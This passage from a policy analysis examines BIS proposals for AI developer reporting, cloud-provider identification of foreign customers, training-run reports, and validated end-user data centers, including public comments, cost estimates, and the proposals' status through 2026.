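Palisade Research wanted BIS to check company reports with the people who worked on the models. It proposed a protected or anonymous channel for employees to report inaccuracies, and quarterly interviews with staff whom BIS would pick from several teams. IAPS favoured a voluntary channel open to outsiders as well as staff. Employees may know that a company withheld a worrying test result, which a chip registry would not reveal, but they are unlikely to remember two years later how many operations a run used. Requiring companies to keep training logs and raw test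 results for a few years would have solved that problem more cheaply than most of these proposals, without giving the government another copy of the companies' secrets.

The proposed rule was weakest against a company that never sent its first notice. Part 702 provides for subpoenas, fines and prison when someone fails to answer a survey or other request for information, but such a company would not have received a request, and section 702.7 added no penalty of its own. The government might have relied on the Defense Production Act itself, but Winston & Strawn doubted that the proposal had "significant bite". The firm was also uneasy that the draft borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from the export rules, under which being aware that something is highly probable can count as knowing it. The draft defined the word but used it in none of its duties, so it is unclear why BIS included it.

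### How to send and store the reports

BIS had good reason to ask commenters how it should collect and store such sensitive information. Its file on a single developer could have included the company's plans for the next six months, how it protected its model weights, and test results showing what its model could do if misused.

SIIA gave the most detailed answer. It advised against email, even for encrypted attachments, because companies often send the password in a second email, so an intruder in the inbox would have both the file and the password. It recommended that BIS keep the information in an isolated system, with strict controls on who could access it and what information could leave. It suggested, as a possible model, the portal that software suppliers use to submit security statements to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

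The draft rule required email for the quarterly notices and confirmations, but let BIS choose a safer method for companies' answers to its questions. But even a notice that a company plans to start a very large training run in the summer would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services.

CCIA asked BIS to write its security measures into the rule. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted assurance that the reports could not be obtained through freedom of information requests. BIS had already said it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. IAPS, by contrast, wanted BIS to share safety-critical information with other bodies under clear criteria, and suggested that the agency might eventually become a clearing house for it.

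SIIA and CCIA also urged BIS to collect no more than it needed. This was sensible security advice, since BIS could not lose information it never collected. But because companies had no duty to retain the records, a shorter report would also have left fewer of them certain to survive.

### The estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. CCIA and SIIA divided this by 15, BIS's upper estimate of the number of companies above the thresholds, and got about 333 hours per company per year, or 83 per quarterly report.

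The lowest average that BIS's figures allow is 333 hours per company, which the Chamber mistakenly called the maximum. The average rises if the 5,000 hours are divided among fewer companies. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours.

All three associations thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low, though none offered another figure. The Chamber gave the best reason, which was that a company would have to bring together the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. Still, 333 hours is about eight weeks' work for one person, and BIS expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to cross the thresholds. Even if the work took several times as long, it would have cost little compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips. SIIA's concern about start-ups was weaker still, since very few of them could afford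 a reportable training run.

Some commenters focused on the burden, but *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe and equitable AI, supported the proposal as a clear way to carry out the executive order.

### What became of the proposal

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. Winston & Strawn expected a final rule in 2025, but BIS had not issued one when President Trump revoked the executive order that January. The draft cited both the order and the Defense Production Act among its authorities, so the revocation alone did not prevent BIS from finishing the rule, but it removed the instruction to do so.

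BIS never finalized the proposal. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still showed Part 702 ending at section 702.6, without the proposed section 702.7. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but no company ever owed a report under it, and the filing dates of 2025 and 2026 passed without legal effect.

BIS can survey AI developers again only while the Defense Production Act remains in force. Congress had extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, but section 705, which authorises the surveys, is not. BIS has evidently continued its survey work since that date. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to additive manufacturing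 (industrial 3D printing).

No federal rule known to be in force in December 2026 requires a US developer to report a training run, or the owner of a domestic cluster to report the cluster, because of its size. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that six companies had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor may well examine a company's records of its training runs, but neither commitment involves sending those records to the government.

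## Customer identity records kept by cloud providers

BIS's plan for quarterly reports would have let developers delete the files supporting their answers, but its earlier proposal for cloud providers, published on 29 January 2024, would have required each provider to create a detailed file on every foreign customer and keep it for at least two years. The Commerce Department would have received mainly descriptions of the providers' procedures for doing this. It would have routinely received a customer's identity only if the customer used the service to train a large AI model.

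### An order about hackers

The identity checks predate the government's interest in AI training. President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to deal with foreign hackers who rented US servers to steal data or spy. The hackers then moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get information through legal process, and foreign resellers made them even harder to trace. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records about them.

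The Biden administration kept the order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, but missed its deadline by two and a half years. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows White House reviews of draft rules, recorded that the department submitted a preliminary request for comments in August 2021 and a full proposal in August 2023, and that the White House announced its approval of the proposal on 19 January 2024. President Biden issued his order on AI midway through that last review. BIS's regulatory agenda for autumn 2023 still described a rule that carried out only the 2021 order, so BIS very probably added the AI provisions during the review.

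The history helps explain what the files would have contained. An investigator looking for a hacker needs a name, a payment trail and a record of connections. The investigator has little use for the number of chips the customer rented, and BIS's list of required information does not include it.

The draft would have required every provider to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), with procedures for identifying customers, verifying the identities of foreign ones and keeping the evidence. US companies that only resold another provider's capacity also counted as providers, but they could adopt the original provider's CIP by agreement. Of the 21 comments the department received in 2021, some favoured a narrow definition of a provider that would exclude sellers of finished software, and others favoured the broadest possible definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose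 a broad definition of the service, reasoning that attackers use many kinds. The definition covered free trials, proxy servers and networks that deliver web content, but not companies that only register domain names.

### Which customers would have needed a file

A provider first had to decide whether a customer was a US person. The term included anyone located in the United States, as it did in the later proposal for quarterly reports, so a foreign student renting a server while in Boston would have counted as one.

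For a company, the provider also had to look at the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercised "substantial control" over it or held at least 25 percent of it. If the company and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the account fell outside the rule. The provider would have needed a file on a Delaware company with a 30 percent shareholder in Dubai. If five people in Dubai each held 20 percent and left the management to an American, the need for a file would have depended on whether any of the five exercised substantial control. BIS left that term undefined and asked commenters about it.

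The draft was unclear about how much proof a provider needed before treating a customer as a US person. One paragraph exempted an account if the provider "determines", after reasonable due diligence, that everyone involved was a US person. Another exempted it if the provider "verifies" this by the same methods it used for foreigners. The second version would have required providers to check the documents of millions of US customers. In explaining the proposal, BIS said that providers would not have to verify the identities of US customers, which supported the first version.

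The explanation also said that providers would collect the basic information from all customers, whereas the draft text required the full list only from foreign ones. In practice, a provider would have had to ask every customer for some information to tell which were foreign. BIS also invited comments on whether providers should then have to securely delete the details of US persons.

The draft set no retention period for the evidence that an account holder was a US person. If a hacker passed as one, the provider would therefore have held only the records it kept for its own reasons. Some commenters had argued in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around any identity check, and BIS did not answer them directly. The check would still have made accounts harder for attackers to open, because they would have needed a convincing false identity for each one instead of a new email address.

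An account could also lose its exemption later. If a US company took on a foreign beneficial owner or resold part of its capacity to a foreigner, the provider would have had to verify that person's identity. The provider would have relied on customers to report new beneficial owners, as its customer identification program had to require.

### What went into the file

From each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have collected at least:

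- the person's full legal name, or every name under which a business traded
- a street address and the places from which the customer would use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction that governed it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone details
- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) from which anyone used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion

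The 2021 order had also listed national identification numbers among the minimum contents of the records. BIS left them out because it concluded from public comments that checking them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish a customer's identity. This departed from the order, but the order had also told the department to avoid undue burdens, and providers would have had to learn the numbering system of each country where they had customers.

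Most of these details fit on one page and seldom change, but the log of IP addresses would have kept growing because the draft called for the date and time of "each such access". A program that connected automatically once a minute would have generated 525,600 entries a year. The draft also required providers to obtain all the listed information before opening an account, but an access log can't exist until the customer uses the account. BIS presumably meant providers to add entries as customers connected, since it tied those entries to "ongoing verification" of who controlled the account.

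Providers would then have had to verify the customer's identity, but BIS did not prescribe any documents for this. Each provider would have chosen between documents, other methods (such as checking details against a database) or both, as long as its procedures let it form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. Several commenters in 2021 had asked for this freedom so that they could respond to new threats. The drawback is that two providers could have held very different evidence about the same customer.

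The CIP also had to set out when a provider would refuse or close an account because it could not verify the customer's identity, and how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake. The draft required verification before an account opened, but it also required providers to set terms for using an account while verification continued, such as restricted permissions. BIS asked commenters whether it should allow such use.

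Besides the customer's details, the provider would have had to keep a copy or description of any document it relied on, a record of the other methods it used and their results, and an account of how it resolved any substantial discrepancy. For example, a customer might give an address in Lisbon but pay with a card issued in Vietnam. If the provider accepted the explanation that the customer had recently moved, it would have had to write that down. Few businesses would otherwise keep such a note, which could be especially useful if the explanation turned out to be false.

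Whether a provider kept a copy of a passport or only a written description matters for the same reason. A data breach would have exposed less if the provider held only a description, but an investigator who later suspected a forgery would have had no image to examine.

### Keeping the file for two years

Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The draft did not specify which date applied when the two differed. If a customer last logged in on 1 March 2025 and the provider closed the account on 1 September 2026, the minimum period could have ended on 1 March 2027 or 1 September 2028.

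On the earlier date, a provider could have deleted the identity file for an account that was still open. BIS saw part of this problem and asked whether a foreign customer who came back after more than two years should have to supply the details again.

BIS chose a two-year retention period so that law enforcement could still get the information if it came to suspect an account. It called this a preliminary conclusion, gave no figures on how long investigations take, and asked about the burden on providers and about alternatives. Many of the 2021 commenters had supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of services. Two years is long enough if the victim notices an attack within months, but some intrusions are discovered after more than two years. If a hacker rented a server for one week in March 2025 and never returned, the provider might have deleted the file by the end of March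 2027. A provider might also have deleted the file on a foreign developer two years after the developer rented chips for a month to train a model and left, even if people were still using the model.

The draft would have required the provider to protect the file, for as long as it held it, from outsiders and from employees who did not need it for their work. It named encryption as one method but accepted others. Providers could still have shared information about threats with one another.

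Commenters had also raised European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with such laws, so that either they did not protect the information in question or an exemption applied. It did not discuss the laws field by field.

### What Commerce would have received

The main document providers would have regularly sent the Commerce Department was a certification form. A provider would have sent one when it set up its customer identification program (CIP) and another each year, no earlier than 60 days before the anniversary of the last form. A new provider would have had to send its first form before giving any foreign customer an account. Between forms, providers would have told the department about significant changes, such as a new way of verifying customers' identities.

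In much of the form, the provider would have described how it verified foreign customers, tracked changes in ownership, and detected malicious activity and large AI training runs. It would also have described its services and customers in foreign countries, stated its total number of customers, and listed every foreign reseller.

The form would have required the most detail about foreign customers whom the provider had failed to verify. For each of their accounts, the provider would have reported the opening date, how and by when it planned to verify the customer, when it would close the account if that failed, and how it would stop the customer from opening another. The draft did not require the customers' names, but it did require any other information about the "nature of the account", which a cautious provider might have read as including some identifying details.

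BIS's explanation and the draft text also differed on reporting how often a provider had been unable to verify a foreign customer. According to the explanation, each annual certification would have indicated the number for the previous year. The text required the provider only to attest that it had kept count, so on a literal reading the government would not have learned the number.

The department could also have required a provider to supply its written customer identification program (CIP) within ten calendar days of a request. If officials found shortcomings, the provider would have had to correct them and resubmit the CIP. BIS asked whether it should instead receive and approve every CIP in advance.

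| Record | Who would have kept it | What Commerce would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, payment and connection details of a provider's own foreign customers | The US provider | Nothing routinely, unless the customer trained a large AI model |
| Evidence of verification and notes on discrepancies | The US provider | Nothing routinely |
| The same files on a foreign reseller's customers | Probably the reseller, abroad | Nothing routinely, with the same exception |
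| Written CIPs of the provider and its foreign resellers | The US provider | Copies within ten days of a request |
| Certification forms | The provider and Commerce | One a year for the provider and one for each foreign reseller |

Under the draft, providers would have kept the identity files. The draft said the files would help "facilitate law enforcement requests", so an investigator would have gone to the provider with a subpoena or other legal demand instead of searching a government database. This would have kept millions of people's payment details out of a single federal system, but Commerce would have judged providers largely by their written programs. A company with an excellent written CIP and careless staff could have passed inspection, because the inspection provision covered the program and did not mention the customer files. The department could have requested an audit of a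 provider's procedures, and an auditor might have opened a sample of files, but the draft did not specify who would carry out the audit or what the department would see.

The penalties were much heavier than those for ignoring a BIS survey. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which a violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Failing to maintain a CIP or send a certification was enough for a civil penalty.

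### Files held by foreign resellers

The draft covered foreign resellers' customers through the resellers' contracts with US providers. A US provider could have done business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own CIP that collected the same information and required the same kind of verification. The US provider would have kept a copy of the reseller's written program and sent the government a yearly certification for it. If the reseller was in Singapore, for example, the files on the final customers would have stayed there.

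The draft rule was less clear about how long resellers had to keep these records. It required a reseller's CIP to meet the paragraph on record-keeping, but that paragraph imposed the two-year duty on "U.S. IaaS providers". This could mean that the reseller had to follow the same two-year rule. It could also mean that the US provider had to keep records of customers it had never dealt with, which would have required copying the reseller's files to the United States. BIS probably intended the first reading, because its cost estimates do not include any such copying. A reseller's lawyer could still have argued that no retention period applied to the reseller.

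US officials would have had little direct power over a reseller abroad, so the provider had to enforce the requirements. If it received evidence that a reseller had no working CIP, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS recognised that this could be difficult under existing contracts and asked for comments. It expected to give providers up to a year to bring their resellers into compliance.

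The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treated it as confidential business information. It still assumed that each affected provider would spend 120 hours of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's time explaining the rule to its resellers, regardless of how many it had. The lists of resellers in the certification forms would have given the government its first real count, which may have been the most valuable information in the forms for anyone trying to trace who was using US computing power abroad.

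In 2021 commenters argued that covering a US cloud company's foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the order, and BIS agreed that a foreign subsidiary was not a US provider. An Irish subsidiary that resold its American parent's capacity would still have needed a CIP as a foreign reseller. But the draft defined a US service as one that a US person owned or that operated on US territory. An Irish subsidiary that sold capacity from its own data center in Dublin would have met neither condition, so the draft apparently would not have required identity records for its customers.

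### Exemptions for providers that police abuse

The 2021 order allowed the Commerce Secretary to exempt providers from most of these duties if they followed good security practices, and the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy adopted the idea. A government initiative listed by the Cyber Policy Portal was meant to set standards for deciding which risk-based approaches qualified for an exemption.

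Under the January 2024 draft, a provider could have qualified for an exemption by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". It would have had to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them, and respond with measures ranging from contacting the customer to closing the account or calling the police. It would also have had to get the program approved by its board or a senior manager, train staff, and supervise its resellers. The Secretary would have consulted the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could have revoked it at any time.

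An exempt provider would not have had to create the identity files, keep records for two years or send the usual certifications. Instead, it would have sent a yearly notice about its deterrence program. The exemption would have replaced records that help investigators after an attack with measures that might prevent one. That may well be a good trade against hackers, but it would have made it harder to find out later who had rented a large amount of computing power for a lawful purpose. A customer who paid on time and attacked nobody would have set off no warning signs and might have left only an email address and a card number.

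An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign customers' large training runs, including each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses. It would therefore have needed much of the same information about those customers as a provider without an exemption.

In 2021, many commenters had hoped for best practices that would let them avoid the cost of identity checks, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. In response, BIS offered exemptions but made providers apply for them.

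Voluntarily giving law enforcement forensic information about attacks would have counted in an applicant's favour, as would joining an industry consortium for what BIS called "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". The consortium was meant to deal with hackers who leave one provider and sign up with the next. No single provider can see the whole pattern, and providers have good reason not to show one another their customer lists. Privacy-preserving techniques could let them compare signs of abuse without revealing whose accounts they were. For example, two providers might convert the card numbers behind abusive accounts into codes and check for matches.

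Under the draft, the consortium would lend tools and expertise to small providers, and members could first try the techniques in a test environment that either industry or the government might run. BIS did not say who would hold any pooled data, for how long, or whether investigators could demand it from the consortium. The data might have stayed with each member or formed a new collection outside both the companies and the government, depending on the design.

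### The cost estimates

BIS estimated the cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because BIS did not know how many companies it would regulate. The low estimate started from 25 providers. The high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the census figures, although BIS conceded that most probably did not resell cloud services.

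The low estimate, by contrast, was too low. It assumed that each provider would open only 100 accounts a year that needed checking, at 20 minutes and about $39 each. BIS noted that four large companies dominate the market, and a company of that size would surely have many more new foreign customers. At $39 each, 100,000 new accounts would cost one provider $3.9 million, about 14 times BIS's low estimate for the whole industry. Software would make each check cheaper, but BIS also left out some costs. It counted only new accounts, although it meant providers to collect information from existing customers too, and it counted only staff time, not secure storage.

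In the high estimate, checking new customers and revising CIPs made up 84 percent of the total cost. The estimated cost of revisions was high because BIS assumed that all 1,837 companies would revise their CIPs three times a year. A realistic estimate would have assumed far fewer companies and far more accounts, but BIS did not publish one.

The estimate of the government's own costs contains an arithmetic error. BIS expected two officials to spend ten hours each on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

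Most commenters in 2021 had warned that identity checks would be a burden. BIS accepted this but noted that providers would have freedom in designing their programs. It rejected a blanket exemption for small companies, arguing that an attacker could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. That argument is sound for hacking, since a hacker needs only one server, but it is weaker for AI training, because a provider too small to afford compliance is unlikely to own enough chips for a very large run.

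### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade body for internet infrastructure companies, asked that the AI provisions let providers rely on their customers' own certifications about the models those customers were training. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule in response.

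Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows that the proposal was still on the agency's list of planned rules at the end of 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year omits it and gives BIS's three priorities as a new framework for AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. That statement covers only the most important planned rules, so the omission suggests neglect more than withdrawal. No provider is known to have been required to submit a certification or keep records for two years under the proposal.

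The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, is still in force. It rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president must renew each year. On 24 March 2026, President Trump renewed it for a year from 1 April in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The notice lists the order among the measures taken under the emergency and marks only the Biden order on AI as revoked.

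BIS could therefore still finish the identity-check rules, though the 2021 order does not require it to. That order required the department only to "propose" regulations, which it did in January 2024. The duties concerning foreign resellers have weaker legal support, because the instruction to write them came from the 2023 order, which has been revoked. BIS might be able to rely on the 2021 order instead, because the draft cited that order and not the 2023 one as its legal authority, and the 2021 order mentions verifying foreigners who sublease US services as well as those who lease them directly.

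Later rules on chips and exports have also addressed customer checks. In January 2025, the day after it published the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS issued a rule on the manufacture of advanced chips that included a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The form covers the chip industry's customers, not those who rent finished chips by the hour. The rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 is more relevant to cloud providers, but it is part of BIS's export controls, not the program that the 2021 order began. A provider's current duties depend on that rule's terms, since the 2024 draft's list of customer details and two-year period have no force on their own.

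## Cloud providers' reports on foreign customers' training runs

Under the January 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would normally have kept its foreign customers' identity files without sending them to the government. Section 7.308 made an exception for customers who trained a large AI model that hackers could misuse. The provider would have had to send the Commerce Department such a customer's name, owners, payment details and connection records, along with facts about the training run. The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, and there is no sign that any provider filed such a report.

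### What would have triggered a report

A provider would have had to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. Because of the words "on behalf of", the provider would have had to report a run even if the account holder was a US person, such as a US subsidiary renting chips for its Japanese parent. The draft also counted proposed transactions, so the duty might have covered a contract still under negotiation.

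The duty to report depended on the provider's "knowledge", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as it did in its export rules. Under that definition, a provider knew of a circumstance if it was aware of a high probability that the circumstance existed. Officials could infer that awareness if the provider had consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. A provider that never looked at its customers' work might not have known what they were training, but it would have had difficulty claiming ignorance of a run if its sales staff had read the customer's announcement of it.

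The words "could result" made this standard harder to apply. If a foreign customer rented 20,000 H100s for 180 days and ran them at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would perform:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is enough for a very large training run, and the provider would have known it from the contract alone. Even if the customer wanted the chips only to answer its users' questions, the contract still "could" have led to training. In its comment on the proposal, SIIA (2024) concluded that providers would have to question virtually anyone who bought computing capacity. It asked BIS to limit the requirement to use that resulted in training. Providers would have found that duty clearer, but BIS would probably have learned of a run only once it was under way.

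### The missing technical conditions

The draft's list of malicious uses included finding software flaws, choosing targets, controlling attacks remotely, tricking people and spreading disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, argued that almost any model that generates text or images could help with the last two. i2Coalition pointed out that even generating phone numbers to dial could aid an attacker.

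BIS planned to narrow the category later through "interpretive rules" from the department. These would set the technical conditions for a model to qualify, possibly including a minimum amount of computing power. BIS had issued none when comments closed on 29 April 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology noted, and no later ones have come to light. The 2023 executive order had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations on a large single-site cluster, to apply until the department chose its own conditions. The draft did not repeat that threshold, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

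i2Coalition also objected to the procedure. An agency can usually issue an interpretive rule without inviting comment, because such a rule explains existing duties and does not create new ones. These conditions would have decided who had to report, and BIS itself called them a "binding interpretation". i2Coalition wanted a chance to comment on them before BIS adopted the reporting duty. This was a reasonable request, and a clear number would also have met much of the complaint about breadth.

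Two industry groups suggested thresholds. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, favoured 10^26 operations, though it conceded that this would miss powerful smaller models and catch customers who used the computing for something other than training. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, suggested the same amount of computing on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit was meant to spare customers who reached the total slowly through other work, but it would also have missed slower training runs. A customer with 12,000 H100s could perform at most 9.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so it would never have reached the threshold. At 40 percent use, it could still have finished a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight months.

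A customer could also have trained a model halfway with one provider, then copied the weights to another and finished there. Neither provider's records would have shown a run large enough to report, and the draft did not address this possibility.

### Cloud credits and runs that grow

In one of BIS's four examples of covered transactions, a US company invests in a foreign company and provides part of the investment as credits for using its computing infrastructure. The US company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model, even if the foreign company pays nothing for computing. An investor would probably know more about its customer's plans than an ordinary provider, having studied the business before buying a share of it. But if the deal came long before the training, the report's figures for the run would be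 little more than guesses.

In another example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The planned model does not meet the technical conditions, but after training begins, a change in the procedure or new evidence about the model's capabilities gives the company reason to believe that it will. The transaction then becomes reportable.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and the client orders a 60-day run of 8 × 10^25, which is below it. On day 40, the client asks for another 20 days at the same pace, bringing the total to about 1.07 × 10^26. The report is due by day 55, although the run will not pass the limit until day 75. The US company is doing the training itself, so it can tell in advance that the run will pass the limit. A provider that only rented out the chips would see a request for 20 more days and might not learn the reason.

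### The deadlines

A provider would have had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when the provider or reseller knew of it, but the draft did not specify which. If a provider signed a contract on 1 March and learned on 1 June that the customer was training a qualifying model, its report could have been due on 16 March or 16 June. BIS presumably meant the later date, since the duty to report depended on knowledge.

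Foreign resellers would also have had 15 days, but they would have reported to the US provider, which would then have had to forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. This deadline made no allowance for late discovery. If a reseller's customer signed on 1 March and the reseller discovered the nature of the run on 10 April, the reseller would have had until 25 April to report, but the provider's deadline for forwarding that report would have passed on 31 March.

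BIS could have asked for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. The provider would also have had to correct a report within 15 days of learning that it had been inaccurate when filed. This requirement did not cover a report that was accurate when filed but later went out of date, for example because the customer doubled the length of the run. But the draft treated a company's statements to the department as continuing in effect until the company notified it otherwise, so a cautious provider would have sent an update.

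### What the provider could have known

The executive order required reports to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. BIS's draft asked for much more.

| Required information | In the provider's own records | Needed from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, address, email and telephone | Yes, if it had checked the customer's identity | Nothing more |
| Beneficial owners, including the ultimate owner | Only what the customer had declared | Names, and any changes |
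| Card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers, and transaction identifiers | Yes | Usually nothing |
| IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | Yes | Nothing |
| Estimated operations in the run | The maximum the rented chips could perform | The planned number |
| Expected start and end dates | Dates of the rental | Dates of the run |
| Training practices, including the type of AI chip | The type of chip | Everything else |
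| Policies for storing and protecting model weights | Protection of its own data center | The customer's own policies |
| Security incidents of the past four years | Breaches of its own systems | Thefts or leaks elsewhere |

The last row covered incidents, including those caused by insiders, that had led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage. The draft did not specify whose incidents these were. BSA assumed BIS meant the customer's incidents and objected that providers generally know nothing about them.

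Commenters broadly agreed that a provider sees little of its customers' work. SIIA said a provider normally knows only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Voci said a provider also knows the period of use, but wanted reports to contain only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure. BSA said many providers deliberately limit their access to customers' data, often because their contracts require it. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) argued that customers would not store sensitive data with a provider that could look at their work.

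i2Coalition went further, stating that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run and therefore cannot know when they are training a model. This was probably too strong for the largest runs. A customer that wants tens of thousands of networked chips has to negotiate for them, and the provider's engineers are likely to hear what the chips are for. But knowing that a customer is training a model does not tell a provider whether someone stole the customer's source code three years ago.

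The provider would have had to ask the customer for this information, and SIIA expected many customers to refuse because they consider it confidential. Existing contracts gave providers no right to the information, so providers would have had to renegotiate those contracts. The provider would also have had to certify that its report was "true, correct, and complete". If a customer concealed a theft of model weights, the provider would have certified a false answer that it had no way to check.

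Section 7.308 did not require anyone to keep the evidence behind a report. The proposal's two-year retention period covered identity records, so a provider could have deleted a customer's answers about a training run after reporting them.

BIS estimated that a report would take a provider 20 minutes on average, and it allowed its own officials 20 hours to review each notification. Twenty minutes might be enough to copy out a customer's payment details, but not to obtain four years of security history from a foreign company.

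### Resellers and penalties

Foreign resellers would have reported through their US providers, so the reseller, the provider and the department could all have held the identity of a reseller's customer. i2Coalition warned that resellers guard their customer lists closely and that sharing them with a supplier would cause serious commercial harm. Its warning was about the identity checks, but the concern applies even more strongly to training reports, because the US provider would have learned from them which of the reseller's customers bought the most computing. The provider could then have offered to serve those customers directly.

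The draft would have let a provider supply a foreign reseller only if the provider made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the reseller reported. A provider that found signs of a violation had to notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation, with evidence, that the reseller was complying or had fixed the problem. If later evidence showed that the reseller had done neither, the provider had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. The draft set no deadline for any of these steps. Suspension would also have cut off the reseller's other customers, even if they had nothing to do with the unreported run.

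Failing to report, filing a false report and failing to suspend a reseller were violations that carried the same penalties as breaking the identity-check rules. For a large training run, the civil penalty was up to twice the value of the transaction. Renting 33,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $143 million, so the penalty for not reporting the deal could have reached $285 million.

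BSA considered the civil penalties sufficient and opposed the criminal ones, arguing that the latter were disproportionate and would make foreign providers more attractive. Criminal penalties applied only to wilful violations, so a provider that had honestly misjudged a customer's plans would not have faced prison. It could still have faced a civil penalty, which BIS expected to use for unintentional violations.

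### The government's case and the risk to foreign business

BIS justified the reports briefly, writing that foreign attackers could rent large-scale computing to train models that would help with or automate their attacks, and that this had raised concern about who was behind certain training runs. Its discussion of the proposal's benefits covered data theft and attacks on networks but not AI training.

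BIS could have made a stronger argument for requiring reports. Identity files help investigators who already suspect an account, but a model built for hacking may not have been used in an attack by the time its training ends. Its developer can copy the weights and close the account, and officials would have no reason to ask the provider for the file. Nor would an export licence application have alerted them to the customer, since BIS did not then apply the export rules to rented computing. A report would have given officials a name while there was still time to ask questions. BSA accepted that know-your-customer rules could be useful if they focused on the most capable models.

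The US-China Business Council doubted that the proposal would stop determined attackers, who could supply valid company details and a harmless description of their work. It also feared that the rules would drive customers to Huawei and Alibaba, which it described as the largest IaaS providers after the US firms. SIIA expected some customers to move to other foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines.

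Cloud providers were most likely to lose customers if the rule stayed vague, because many ordinary foreign businesses would then have faced questions about their work. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have affected very few customers, and those few would have had trouble finding enough advanced chips elsewhere, particularly from Chinese providers, since US export controls restricted those providers' access to such chips.

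Japanese and German business groups also objected. They were among the eleven associations that signed the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which asked the department to consider limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern". That would have exempted companies in allied countries from the reports. But a company from a country of concern could have rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, so providers would still have had to find out who owned their customers.

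The letter also asked the department to develop a rule for the AI reports separate from the one for identity checks. The 2021 consultation had covered only the identity checks.

BSA proposed that foreign customers report directly to the US government once they used a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that the customer had given notice, so it would not have to collect or certify facts about the model. US officials would have little power over a foreign company that lied, but any company that wanted to use the chips would still have had to file a report.

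## Records and reports of approved overseas data centers, October 2024

BSA's idea of having foreign companies report directly to the US government resembled a program that BIS opened to overseas data centers later in 2024. Under a final rule that took effect on 2 October 2024, a data center could apply to become a validated end user (VEU). Suppliers could send an approved center advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment, and the center would report to BIS twice a year on its chips and customers.

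### The validated end-user bargain

An exporter normally applies for a licence to send particular goods to a particular buyer, and officials examine each application before the goods leave. Under validated end-user (VEU) status, the buyer instead lets US officials examine its business at the start, promises to follow their conditions and accepts later checks.

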